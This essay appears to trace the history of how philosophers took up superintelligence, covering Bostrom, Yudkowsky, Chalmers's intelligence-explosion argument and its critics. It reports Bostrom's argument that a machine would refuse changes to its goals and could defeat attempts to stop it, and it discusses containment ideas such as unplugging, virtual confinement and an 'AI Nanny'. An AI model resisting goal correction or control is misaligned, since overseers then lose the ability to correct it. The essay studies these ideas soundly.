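The paper's acknowledgements credit five people, none of them an academic philosopher, with especially helpful suggestions: Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, Carl Feynman, Anders Sandberg and Peter McCluskey. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Finney and Hanson among the mailing list's notable members, along with Bostrom, Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted the paper in 2006, eight years after it first appeared.

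In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government, and that their doctrine explicitly excluded socialists. A philosopher who came across superintelligence through the Extropians would also have met political views unrelated to whether machines could outthink people.

Bostrom wanted a more academic setting, and he helped found the World Transhumanist Association for people who hoped to overcome humanity's biological limits with technology. Its mission statement, in Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998), gives the aim of "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". According to Bostrom's *ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper* (1998), the first issue of the association's *Journal of Transhumanism* carried Moravec's work on when computers would match the brain. After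 a reader complained that the journal was too much like an academic publication, Anders Sandberg (2000) replied that this was intentional, and that its peer review and strict citations were meant to make transhumanism respectable. But peer review mainly reassures people who trust the reviewers, and most philosophers had little reason to know who the journal's reviewers were.

Some of the Extropians also used a smaller mailing list called Polymath. One of them complained that its discussions were intelligent but completely inbred. McCluskey answered that six months on Polymath had influenced him more than two years on the main list. Bostrom agreed with McCluskey, saying that the supposed inbreeding was largely a matter of exploring fewer issues in greater depth.

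By 2005 Bostrom was directing Oxford's new Future of Humanity Institute. *The Philosophy of the Future* (2005), a post on the widely read academic philosophy blog Leiter Reports, treated the institute with some amusement. It described the transhumanist vision, mentioned that the association might soon have a professionally designed logo, and added "what could be better?" Neither the post nor its only reader comment, which was about whether everyone would have access to new technologies, mentioned superintelligence.

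### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky had no academic career to protect. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes him as self-taught and says he never attended college. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he recalled reading a passage by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge about a point in history beyond which nobody could extrapolate. He immediately thought that Vinge was right and that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

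A few months later, aged seventeen, Yudkowsky put an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity" on the web. In *Sites* (1996), his message about it to the Extropians, he wrote that the essay included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

Chalmers quotes one of the essay's arguments, which is about speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that machines of human ability take over the designing. After two years they run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the next in six months. The intervals never total more than four years, however many doublings there are, so speed would become infinite within that time. Chalmers points out that physical limits would eventually stop this. The argument also counts only the time the designers spend thinking, not the time needed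 to build a factory and test the chips. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but later marked the essay obsolete and dropped the estimate.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to help bring about the singularity, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. His priorities then changed as he came to think that a machine able to rewrite itself would tend to keep its original goals, so the first such machine's goals might determine the future. He later described everything he had written up to 2002 as obsolete.

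### Bostrom's argument about goals

In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), Bostrom urged philosophers to found a "philosophy of superintelligence", which he considered as legitimate a subject as aesthetics. He expected some of them to object that nobody could know anything about such matters, but replied that this objection was itself a philosophical claim that needed an argument.

Bostrom, for example, imagined a machine that fully understands and controls its own workings. Its owners promise it pleasure for solving a problem in physics. If its ultimate goal is pleasure, it will ignore the physics and switch on the pleasure directly. Bostrom concluded that such a machine needs a goal outside itself, such as actually solving the problem. It would then have no reason to fool itself into believing it had succeeded, because a false belief would not achieve that goal.

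Bostrom made the fuller argument six years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that a superintelligence might be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it, so what happened to people would depend on its goals, which need not resemble human ones. It might want only to serve humanity, or only to make as many paperclips as possible. With the second goal, it would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

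People also could not count on a superintelligent machine to grow out of a bad goal. A machine whose main goal is X will judge any proposed change by whether it helps to achieve X. Switching to goal Y would probably achieve less of X, so the machine will normally refuse. The paperclip maker would therefore keep making paperclips. Bostrom found this reasoning reassuring in one respect, because a machine that started out friendly would try to stay friendly. He compared it to a true friend, who does not want to become somebody who would hurt you.

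Bostrom acknowledged that the argument might not apply to people, who have competing desires and perhaps no single main goal. He recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit main goal partly so that the argument would apply to it. It is less clear whether the argument applies to a machine that learns its behaviour from examples and has no explicit goal.

Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could surpass people at moral reasoning, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, and still want something other than what it knew was right. A philosopher might object that it would understand morality too well to care only about paperclips. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether moral knowledge has to motivate the person who has it, but the paper does not discuss this debate. Its ten references include two of Bostrom's own papers and two of Yudkowsky's web documents,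 but nothing from a mainstream philosophy journal.

At the time, Bostrom advised building a superintelligence with great care, but as soon as possible. He thought people would probably build one eventually, and that one with good goals could protect humanity from other dangers, especially weapons made with nanotechnology.

The paper was six pages long and appeared in a volume from a cybernetics institute. The same year, Bostrom published *When Machines Outsmart Humans* in *Futures*, a journal about forecasting and long-term change, and five commentators responded. His reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, restated his case that there was a substantial probability of machines outsmarting people within fifty years, that the consequences would be immense, and that the prospect therefore deserved serious attention. One commentator, Ellen Jenkins, had agreed that it deserved attention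 but objected on other points. By 2003, then, the subject had some academic readers, though probably few of them were philosophers.

### Complaints about academic philosophy

Yudkowsky explained in 2008 why he made little use of philosophers' work. One of his examples was modal logic, the formal study of what is possible or necessary. Philosophers often explain possibility in terms of possible worlds, or ways that things could have been. Yudkowsky thought this left the word "possible" as mysterious as before, because somebody building an AI has only the actual world to build it in and needs to know what computation leads a mind to judge that something is possible.

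He also complained that philosophers collected positions and arguments without settling anything. They were still debating whether there could be zombies, beings physically identical to people but with no conscious experience. He argued that an AI designer could not wait for them, and might discover that an answer was wrong only when the mistake proved fatal. He made exceptions for a few philosophers, including Dennett and Derek Parfit.

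Some of Yudkowsky's readers defended the philosophy profession. One pointed out that modal logics were formal systems, and that having several was no worse than having several geometries. Another said philosophers did want the kind of explanation Yudkowsky was asking for, but could not persuade one another to accept any particular one. A less polite reader told him to publish in a leading philosophy journal, and said he was a very smart crank until he did. Yudkowsky told Hanson that he would give journal papers a higher priority if he were trying to start a tradition that could continue without him.

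Luke Muehlhauser, later the institute's head, thought the two sides were closer than they seemed. *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, his post on Yudkowsky's forum, argues that the forum's usual positions had been standard among followers of the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine for half a century. Yudkowsky was unimpressed, and said he had worked out his positions when he needed them and only afterwards looked for the nearest philosophical equivalent.

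Muehlhauser nevertheless shared much of Yudkowsky's low opinion of philosophy. He thought a paper on a well-worn puzzle about knowledge was more likely to be published than one on how a machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself. But he regretted that Yudkowsky had scattered his ideas over hundreds of blog posts in his own vocabulary. This made it hard for even a sympathetic philosopher to respond, because there was often no standard article to cite.

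### Chalmers's route to the subject

In a later reply to critics, David Chalmers recalled that he first thought about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. The idea felt like his own, although he had probably picked it up from others, perhaps from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In 1996 he argued vigorously that such an explosion was possible on the Australian television programme *Lateline*, in a discussion with Lenat and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The following year he found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website. He thought throughout that the topic was important, but he published his paper on it only in 2010, after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York.

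Chalmers does not say why he waited. He may have had nothing to add, or have been busy with his work on consciousness. But he said he wanted to make the discussion more rigorous and to bring the issues to academic philosophers. A well-known professor could do this at much less risk than a doctoral student who still had to find a job. Yudkowsky used the zombie argument as an example of philosophers wasting time, but Chalmers, its best-known defender, was still unusually open to ideas from outside the profession.

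Philosophers discussed some ideas that sounded as strange as superintelligence, so strangeness alone probably doesn't explain the delay. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom describes the Doomsday argument, according to which people should expect humanity to end sooner than they otherwise would. Suppose one urn contains ten numbered balls and another a million, and you draw number 7 from one of them. You have almost certainly picked the urn with ten. Similarly, the argument goes, a person who is roughly the sixty billionth human ever born should think it more likely that there will be 100 billion people in total than many trillions.

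Philosophers had already written a good deal about the Doomsday argument. It came from an astrophysicist, Brandon Carter, and had reached them through an article in *Nature* and a book by the philosopher John Leslie. Its respectable origin probably helped, but that was not enough by itself, since Good was an eminent academic and few people took up his 1965 paper on machine superintelligence. The Doomsday argument was also a compact puzzle about probability that philosophers could work on without learning anything about computers. Bostrom worked on both the Doomsday argument and superintelligence in London, and wrote his doctoral thesis on the kind of reasoning behind the former.

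## 2009 to 2012: Chalmers's argument and the replies to it

Chalmers gave his talk on the intelligence explosion at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and then at universities from New York to Delhi and at the West Point military academy. The 59-page written version appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. In it he guessed that academics had resisted the idea because of its "highly speculative flavour", and said this was a shame. He thought people could speculate with some rigour. If he stated the argument as a list of premises, an opponent would have to say which one was false, and readers could judge how plausible the denial was.

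### Three premises

Without some of its qualifications, the argument goes as follows:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, then soon afterwards there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. Other people who expected a singularity thought it would come sooner. Vernor Vinge, for example, predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers gave human-level AI a better than even chance before 2100, but his argument does not need it to come that early. The long time frame makes the premises easier to defend but the conclusion less urgent, since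 somebody could accept the argument and still expect human-level AI to be three hundred years away.

His main argument for the first premise starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to laws. He argues that engineers will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its usual patterns of behaviour. If they do, he concludes, they will have human-level AI.

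Each of the older objections to machine minds applies to some step of Chalmers's argument. Lucas denied that the mind is a machine, Dreyfus and Penrose denied that a computer could emulate it, and Searle and Block denied that the emulation would necessarily think. Chalmers sets Searle's and Block's objections aside by defining intelligence as behaviour, but he therefore cannot claim that the machines in his conclusion would have minds. When he later considers whether a person could live on inside a computer, he needs a separate argument that a copy of the brain's computational structure would be conscious.

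Somebody could still object that the brain is not a mechanism. Although Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical world, he saw little evidence that anything nonphysical affects behaviour in a way that engineers could not reproduce. He did not consider the question entirely settled.

The other argument for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2012, when the journal published a symposium of 26 articles on the paper, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, discussed a weakness in this reasoning. If only one of a million planets with simple life ever produced an intelligent species, the members of that species would still look back on an evolutionary history that succeeded.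 They might conclude that success is easy, because nobody would exist on the other planets to notice the failures. Octopuses provide better evidence, because they evolved their intelligence separately and people would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses were clever.

Chalmers found this discussion persuasive enough to give the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. The first premise therefore depends mostly on emulation, which other contributors thought was much harder than he supposed. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield pointed out that neurons change as they adapt to new situations. Chalmers answered that a simulation could include these changes too, given enough time. He thought scientists could probably simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside the neurons and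 in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

Emulation is less help with the second premise. Chalmers says that to get from human-level AI to something better, engineers need an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation has a similar limitation, since even a perfect copy of an average brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because researchers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

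So the method Chalmers relies on most for his first premise cannot establish the second without help. He saw the problem, and suggested that emulated brains would help researchers find an extendible method. Large groups of emulations running on fast computers could do research, and scientists could experiment on them to learn how thinking works. That seems reasonable, though it adds another step that could take longer than expected.

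### Whether the gains would continue

The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most crucial assumption in his argument for the premise and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

Suppose the cleverest human scores 100 on some scale, and the first machine to do better scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the scores go 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75, and never reach 120. But if every gain is at least 10 points, the twentieth machine scores at least 300, and the scores keep rising without limit. Any fixed minimum gain, even a tenth of a point, would eventually take the scores past any given level.

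In an intermediate case, the gains are 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, which shrink towards zero while their total grows without limit. But gaining the first 100 points would take more than twelve thousand generations of machines, which could hardly count as "soon afterwards" unless each generation were extremely quick.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in the symposium that Chalmers's argument was unsound, because a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition in the argument, under which a machine counts as the next in the series only if it beats its designer by at least a fixed amount. If that amount is 10 points, a machine that gains only 5 does not count, so McDermott's series stops after the first machine and does not show that the premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

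Chalmers was right about the logic, but his answer doesn't resolve the worry about diminishing returns. McDermott's arithmetic describes what would happen if the proportionality thesis were false, and the definition doesn't make it true. Both men needed evidence about whether better designers keep producing better designers, and neither had much.

Chalmers wrote that a small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average human, can lead to a large difference in the result, in this case between a computer and nothing of importance. The example shows that a little more ability can matter a great deal, but it does not show the kind of gain the thesis requires, because the computer that Turing helped to invent was not a better designer than Turing. Turing also depended on a century of other people's mathematics and engineering.

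At a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested a parody of the argument. Suppose somebody trains a superteacher, who is better than every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher can train an even better one, and there will be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers thought the difference might be that the limits of the human brain would stop the pupils from improving, whereas a designer of AI can change the system itself, but he said the analogy was still worth thinking about. It shows that Good's reasoning does not guarantee an explosion in every skill that can be applied to itself.

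The thesis has to hold only until superintelligence is reached. If that requires a hundredfold increase in ability and each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, 49 generations are enough. Chalmers also argued that speed could make up for some lack of ingenuity. McDermott had allowed that there might be hundreds of machines slightly more intelligent than people. Chalmers said that if they ran fast enough to do the work of the Manhattan Project in a second, together they would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

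A more basic difficulty is that the size of each gain in intelligence depends on the scale used to measure it. If four machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on a test, each scores twice as high as the last. If the examiner reports the logarithms of these scores instead, the same machines score 2, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, and the percentage gains get smaller each time. Chalmers knew that a change of scale could make the argument fail, and asked for a scale that fits people's ordinary judgements of intelligence. But ordinary judgements give little guidance about how much more intelligent one superhuman machine is than another.

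Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence, to avoid relying on a single measure of it. This version requires an ability that lets anyone who has more of it create systems with proportionately more still. Programming might be an example. Gains in that ability must also lead to gains in others, such as skill at science or war. He considered it an open question how closely such abilities would increase together.

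Chalmers hoped the symposium would examine these matters, and was mildly disappointed that no contributor concentrated on the proportionality thesis. David Thorstad later criticized the growth assumptions in much more detail.

### What might prevent an explosion

All three premises come with the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motives. People might decide not to build the machines, governments might forbid them, or the machines might decide not to build successors. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely defeaters.

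When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, someone asked whether the American government might try to prevent an intelligence explosion because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, because doing so would only make another country more likely to get there first. Chalmers concluded that an arms race was possible.

The middle part of the paper is about how to get a good outcome if nobody prevents the explosion. Chalmers distinguishes two views about an intelligent machine's values, named after the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On the Humean view, values are largely independent of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could have almost any values. On the Kantian view, a rational being can revise its values by reasoning. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), Chalmers and most AI researchers were more inclined to the Humean view. If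 that view is right, the choice of a machine's values is much more important, because nobody can rely on the machine to improve them later. The Humean view is also close to what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis.

### Pigliucci's attack on the talk

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak at the City University of New York in 2009 and attacked him in a blog post the next day. Pigliucci wrote that Chalmers read too much science fiction, and made fun of his haircut, but he also raised several serious objections. He objected that Chalmers projected the growth of computing power into the future, which is a bad way to predict something whose causes nobody understands. He also complained that Chalmers would not define his levels of AI, and challenged other people to refute his premises when he should have given reasons for them. Pigliucci thought the defeaters reduced the conclusion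 to saying that something is true unless something proves it false.

They even disagreed about what Chalmers had said. When Pigliucci raised the first objection after the talk, Chalmers denied using the word "extrapolation", but Pigliucci's colleagues later agreed that Chalmers had used it several times. A reader of the blog linked to a recording of the talk and said that Chalmers did define the levels.

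The published paper is much less open to these criticisms. In it, Chalmers defines the levels, argues for each premise, and says that hardware trends are not a good guide. He also defines a defeater narrowly enough that the conclusion is not empty. If a machine tries to design a better one but isn't intelligent enough, that does not count as a defeater, and the argument has failed. Pigliucci had a stronger case when he complained that Chalmers relied on an unspecified ability connected in an unspecified way to others. Chalmers gives programming as an example of such an ability but does not specify the connection.

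Pigliucci also asked why people could not just unplug a dangerous machine. They could if they recognised the danger in time, agreed about it, and still controlled the machine's power supply. Chalmers suggested confining early machines to a virtual world until people knew whether they were safe.

The post ended by saying that this sort of thing "gives philosophy a bad name". But the published paper made the subject easier for others to take up. One sympathetic blogger noted that writers on the singularity could now cite a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher of mind. A reader replied that critics would bring up Chalmers's views on zombies.

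### Who replied in 2012

The symposium began with a conversation at a party after a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson, where Chalmers had given his talk. He and Uziel Awret, who became the guest editor, agreed that the talk would suit a special issue. Awret invited philosophers, AI researchers, scientists, futurists and science fiction writers, and received enough articles for two issues.

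In his reply, Chalmers sorted the 26 articles by their attitude to the singularity. He gave approximate numbers for some groups and named the authors in each group, so readers can count the authors by profession. Two articles had two authors each, for a total of 28 authors.

| Chalmers's group | Articles | Philosophers | AI researchers | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholehearted supporters | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
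| Sympathetic | 11 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wholehearted sceptics | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| In no group | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The five sympathetic philosophers were Bostrom, Barry Dainton, Eric Steinhart, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. Dennett and Jesse Prinz were mildly sceptical, and Selmer Bringsjord was a wholehearted sceptic. Richard Brown, who wrote about zombies in simulated worlds, is in none of the groups.

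These numbers are not a poll of the profession, because Awret chose many of the contributors and people who thought the subject was silly had little reason to spend weeks writing about it. None of the philosophers was a wholehearted supporter, and the sympathetic group includes authors who discussed the possibility of a singularity in a friendly way without saying that it was likely.

The philosophers wrote eight articles between them. Three were mainly about whether there would be a singularity, two were about consciousness, two were about personal identity, and one, by Steinhart, was about connections with other subjects such as theology. None was mainly about how to make a singularity turn out well. Philosophers were willing to respond to an idea that seemed speculative once a prominent colleague had written about it and an editor had asked them to, but most of them used the opportunity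 to discuss problems that philosophers already worked on.

Two AI researchers and an economist wrote the articles about getting a good outcome. One researcher, Ben Goertzel, proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine slightly more intelligent than people that would watch for attempts to build anything stronger until scientists understood the risks. Chalmers replied that such a machine would be harder to build than an ordinary one of the same intelligence, so somebody would probably build a stronger machine without its restrictions before the nanny was ready. The economist, Robin Hanson, suggested contracts like those between older and younger generations. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer a far more powerful machine, or that it would have much reason to respect their laws.

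Hanson objected instead that the main argument's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average scores on intelligence tests already rise by about three points a decade, and cultures develop too, so he thought superintelligence would eventually arrive anyway. Chalmers answered that three points a decade is only 90 points in three hundred years. That would be enough to surpass the cleverest people alive now, but it is far smaller than the gap between a person and a mouse.

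According to Chalmers, four of the seven wholehearted sceptics did not really engage with the premises. Three of them thought that AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence, and named understanding, the body and culture. This was a familiar line of criticism, since Dreyfus had also stressed the body. Chalmers replied that engineers could give a machine a robotic body and put it among other intelligent machines, and that the argument works equally well with "understanding" in place of "intelligence".

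Chalmers was also cautious about some of his supporters. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told philosophers to stop discussing the singularity in the abstract, saying that his own designs for self-improving programs were already well on the way to it. Chalmers pointed out that the working versions were far less advanced than the theory. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics made a singularity inevitable, but his argument depended on the assumption that the universe must end in collapse, which Chalmers expected most physicists to question.

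### Bringsjord and Prinz

Bringsjord (2011) argued that belief in the singularity is fideistic, or based on faith. On the view he calls moderate rationalism, a person who believes something of this kind must have at least one "evident" argument for it. By that standard, Chalmers had not justified believing in the singularity. But Chalmers did not claim to have a conclusive argument. He said only that people should take the idea very seriously, which requires much less evidence.

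In the symposium, Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation, which puts all ordinary computers in one class because each could run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. The theory also describes more powerful devices that would solve problems no ordinary computer can solve. Bringsjord argued that a machine in the ordinary class can never create one in the more powerful class, so a series of machines that starts from ordinary AI will never reach superintelligence. He added that people belong to the more powerful class, so AI will not even reach the human level.

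Chalmers replied that a machine's class has little to do with how intelligent it is. If people are in the ordinary class, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and there is no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of it. If people are in the higher class, some natural process in the brain must put them there, and engineers might learn to use that process. A computer that could control physical equipment might even build a device that uses it. Chalmers gave much the same reply to Penrose, and it seems to succeed unless Bringsjord has an independent reason to think that superintelligence requires more than an ordinary computer can do.

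Prinz's objection began with Bostrom's simulation argument. If advanced civilisations run enormous numbers of simulated worlds with people in them, then most people who have ever lived are simulated, and any given person probably is too. Prinz inferred that if a singularity is likely, it has probably already happened, and that superintelligent beings created the present world as a simulation. He argued that such beings would not want rivals, so they would destroy humanity before it could build a superintelligence of its own. One of Chalmers's defeaters would therefore be almost certain to occur.

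Chalmers had some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but questioned its last step. Scientists often leave a simulation running overnight and look only at the results, and superintelligent beings might run millions of universes in the same way. They would then have little to fear from the inhabitants and no reason to interfere. Prinz also gave more ordinary ways humanity might destroy itself first, including disease and weapons. Chalmers could accept these without changing his argument, since his conclusion allows for disasters.

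### Dennett's reply

Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praised Chalmers's paper as "an exercise of sweet reasonableness" but said it had not changed his mind about its topic. He called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime" because he thought it diverted attention from people's dependence on the internet, a more serious threat that had already arrived. He said the same in a 2015 essay, where he listed Chalmers with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the "illustrious converts" to the idea of the singularity.

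Dennett's one objection to the argument itself was that any measure of intelligence humans invented would be too human-centred to measure anything else properly. Chalmers replied that it would at least measure something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter a great deal.

The rest of the article was about a much older disagreement about consciousness. Chalmers held that a complete physical account of the brain would not explain why there is any experience. But he also thought that a silicon brain with the right organisation would be conscious. He had defended this second view by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour would not change, so if their experience gradually faded, they would still insist that everything looked as vivid as before. Chalmers found this very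 hard to believe. Dennett thought the example should have convinced Chalmers that there is nothing to consciousness beyond the job the neurons do.

Chalmers answered that the example shows only that brains and their silicon copies are alike, so any gap between the physical facts and experience in one would also exist in the other. Dennett had also suggested seven motives that might explain Chalmers's persistence, including fame, and Chalmers called these attempts at psychoanalysis hopeless. He wrote that it would be nice to see Dennett take both consciousness and the singularity seriously.

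Dennett had defended machine minds for decades, yet he gave oddly little space to what they might do. His article suggests that he considered the question unimportant rather than confused. He and Chalmers finally debated the subject itself in 2019, in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, where Chalmers said that the roughly hundred billion human minds that have existed occupy only a tiny corner of the space of possible minds.

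### Whether people could join the machines

In the last part of his paper, Chalmers asks what place people would have in a world with superintelligent machines. One possibility is uploading, or transferring a person's brain processes to a computer, where the upload might later be able to improve itself. Corabi and Schneider doubted that anyone would survive uploading.

Corabi and Schneider began with a method that destroys the brain during scanning and starts up a copy somewhere else. A person who used it could be in Australia one moment and in the United States the next, without passing through anywhere in between. They argued that objects do not move like that. Chalmers thought that some do, since a university can move to another town by decree of its governors and nobody says it has ceased to exist. Corabi and Schneider might answer that a university is too unlike a person for this to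 help, but they had said that their argument should also work for people who are entirely physical, and Chalmers did not see why the rule should be stricter for such people than for universities.

They also rejected gradual uploading, in which computer parts replace the neurons one at a time. If it preserved a person, they argued, it could preserve the same person in two places at once. Chalmers thought they had pictured a copy being put together elsewhere and switched on at the end. In the procedure he had in mind, each new part is connected to what remains of the original brain, so the system is 1 per cent silicon, then 2 per cent, and so on. He granted that some version of the procedure might produce two people. But so might dividing a living brain in half, a case that had puzzled philosophers long before anyone suggested uploading.

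Chalmers himself suspected that there might be no deep fact about whether a person survives such changes. Corabi and Schneider were still pessimistic about both methods in a chapter published in 2014. Their doubts do not count against any of Chalmers's three premises, which is why he could list the pair among the sympathetic authors. But the doubts make a singularity look less attractive, because people could not count on keeping up with the machines by joining them.

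### A one per cent chance and a hundred people

McDermott, like Dennett, thought there were better things to worry about, and mentioned environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that one topic can be important even if another is more important. If there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, it is clearly a good idea for at least a hundred people to think hard about it now. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

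Some invented figures help to test this. A hundred researchers at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 billion over a century. Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance of a singularity, that one singularity in ten would kill everybody, and that the researchers' work would prevent one in a thousand of those disasters. They would then have a one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity. About seven billion people were alive in 2012, so this is equivalent to saving 7,000 lives at about $290,000 each. American government agencies are often willing to spend several million dollars to prevent a death, so the research would be good value, even without counting future generations.

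But if the work would prevent only one disaster in a million, saving each life would cost about $290 million, and the money would do far more good elsewhere. Nobody in 2012 had a reliable way to choose between these two figures. A critic could therefore accept the 1 per cent and still refuse to pay for the research, so the 1 per cent is a much weaker reason to fund it than Chalmers's remark suggests.

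Chalmers anticipated this. He admitted that the thinking might not improve the outcome, but said that nobody could make a reasoned judgement about that without doing a good deal of thinking first. This is a fair reason for a trial, but a weaker one for a permanent field of research. A trial in which the same hundred people worked for ten years would cost $200 million on the figures above, and they might conclude that there was nothing useful to do yet.

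A critic might also object that the same reasoning would justify a hundred researchers for every alarming idea that somebody cannot rule out. That would be a good objection if "1 per cent" meant only "possible", but Chalmers had at least given an argument for his estimate. A sceptic who thought the probability was one in a billion would have to say which premise was so unlikely. Most of the sceptics in the symposium did not try to estimate the probability.

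His claim also leaves open who the hundred people should be. Chalmers thought that academic philosophers and scientists might have much to contribute, but a university that accepted his reasoning could still have hired computer scientists.

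## 2012 to 2016: Bostrom's book and its philosophical critics

Dreyfus and Bostrom both spoke at a conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki, Greece, in October 2011. Vincent Müller, the philosopher who organised the conference, wrote in *Report for "The Reasoner"* (Müller 2011) that he saw a "move towards respectability" for discussion of the singularity. The next year he published Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence and Dreyfus's attack on the whole idea together in *Theory and philosophy of AI* (Müller 2012), a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*. In his introduction, Müller called machines surpassing human intelligence a "now acceptable notion". He was not a detached observer, since he had a fellowship at Oxford, where Bostrom worked.

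### Dreyfus on first steps

In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had used it against the AI researchers of the 1960s. The fallacy is to take limited early success as a sign that the whole project will succeed. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of researchers who imagine a continuum with AI at the end of it, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

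A monkey climbing a tree gets slightly closer to the moon, but it will never get there by climbing better. Dreyfus thought that AI researchers kept meeting an obstacle, common sense, that they likewise could not overcome by improving the same methods.

His paper cites Chalmers, but Chalmers had not committed the fallacy, because his main argument, that engineers will eventually be able to emulate the brain, does not depend on early successes in AI. Dreyfus wrote that there was no reason to think AI was even possible, but the first-step fallacy cannot support so strong a claim. It gives a reason to distrust one kind of evidence for progress, and some first steps do lead to further progress. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include the chess computer Deep Blue and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Deep Blue's methods had little use outside games, but GPT-3's successors are today's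 general-purpose AI systems.

Dreyfus also thought that religion and technology were converging in the excitement about the singularity, because materialists who feared death hoped to turn themselves into information and live forever. He suggested that they learn to face their "embodied finitude", and perhaps enjoy it. His explanation fits some of Kurzweil's admirers, but it is no answer to Bostrom, whose paper in the same issue was about how a superintelligence might destroy everybody.

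The philosopher Jim Moor gave the conference's last keynote and warned of a "last step fallacy", the mistake of refusing to start work on robot ethics because nobody knows whether fully responsible robots will ever exist. His point is a useful reply to anyone who argues that universities should leave the subject alone simply because the forecasts are doubtful.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) took up an old debate that his 2003 paper had left out, about whether moral knowledge has to motivate the person who has it. He also named his claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as axes at right angles on a graph, where nearly every point is a possible agent. Bostrom allowed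 a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrated this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no side on that, but pointed out that the man might still be a brilliant planner. In the same way, a machine that filled the world with paperclips might fail some philosophers' tests of rationality and still be very good at achieving its goal.

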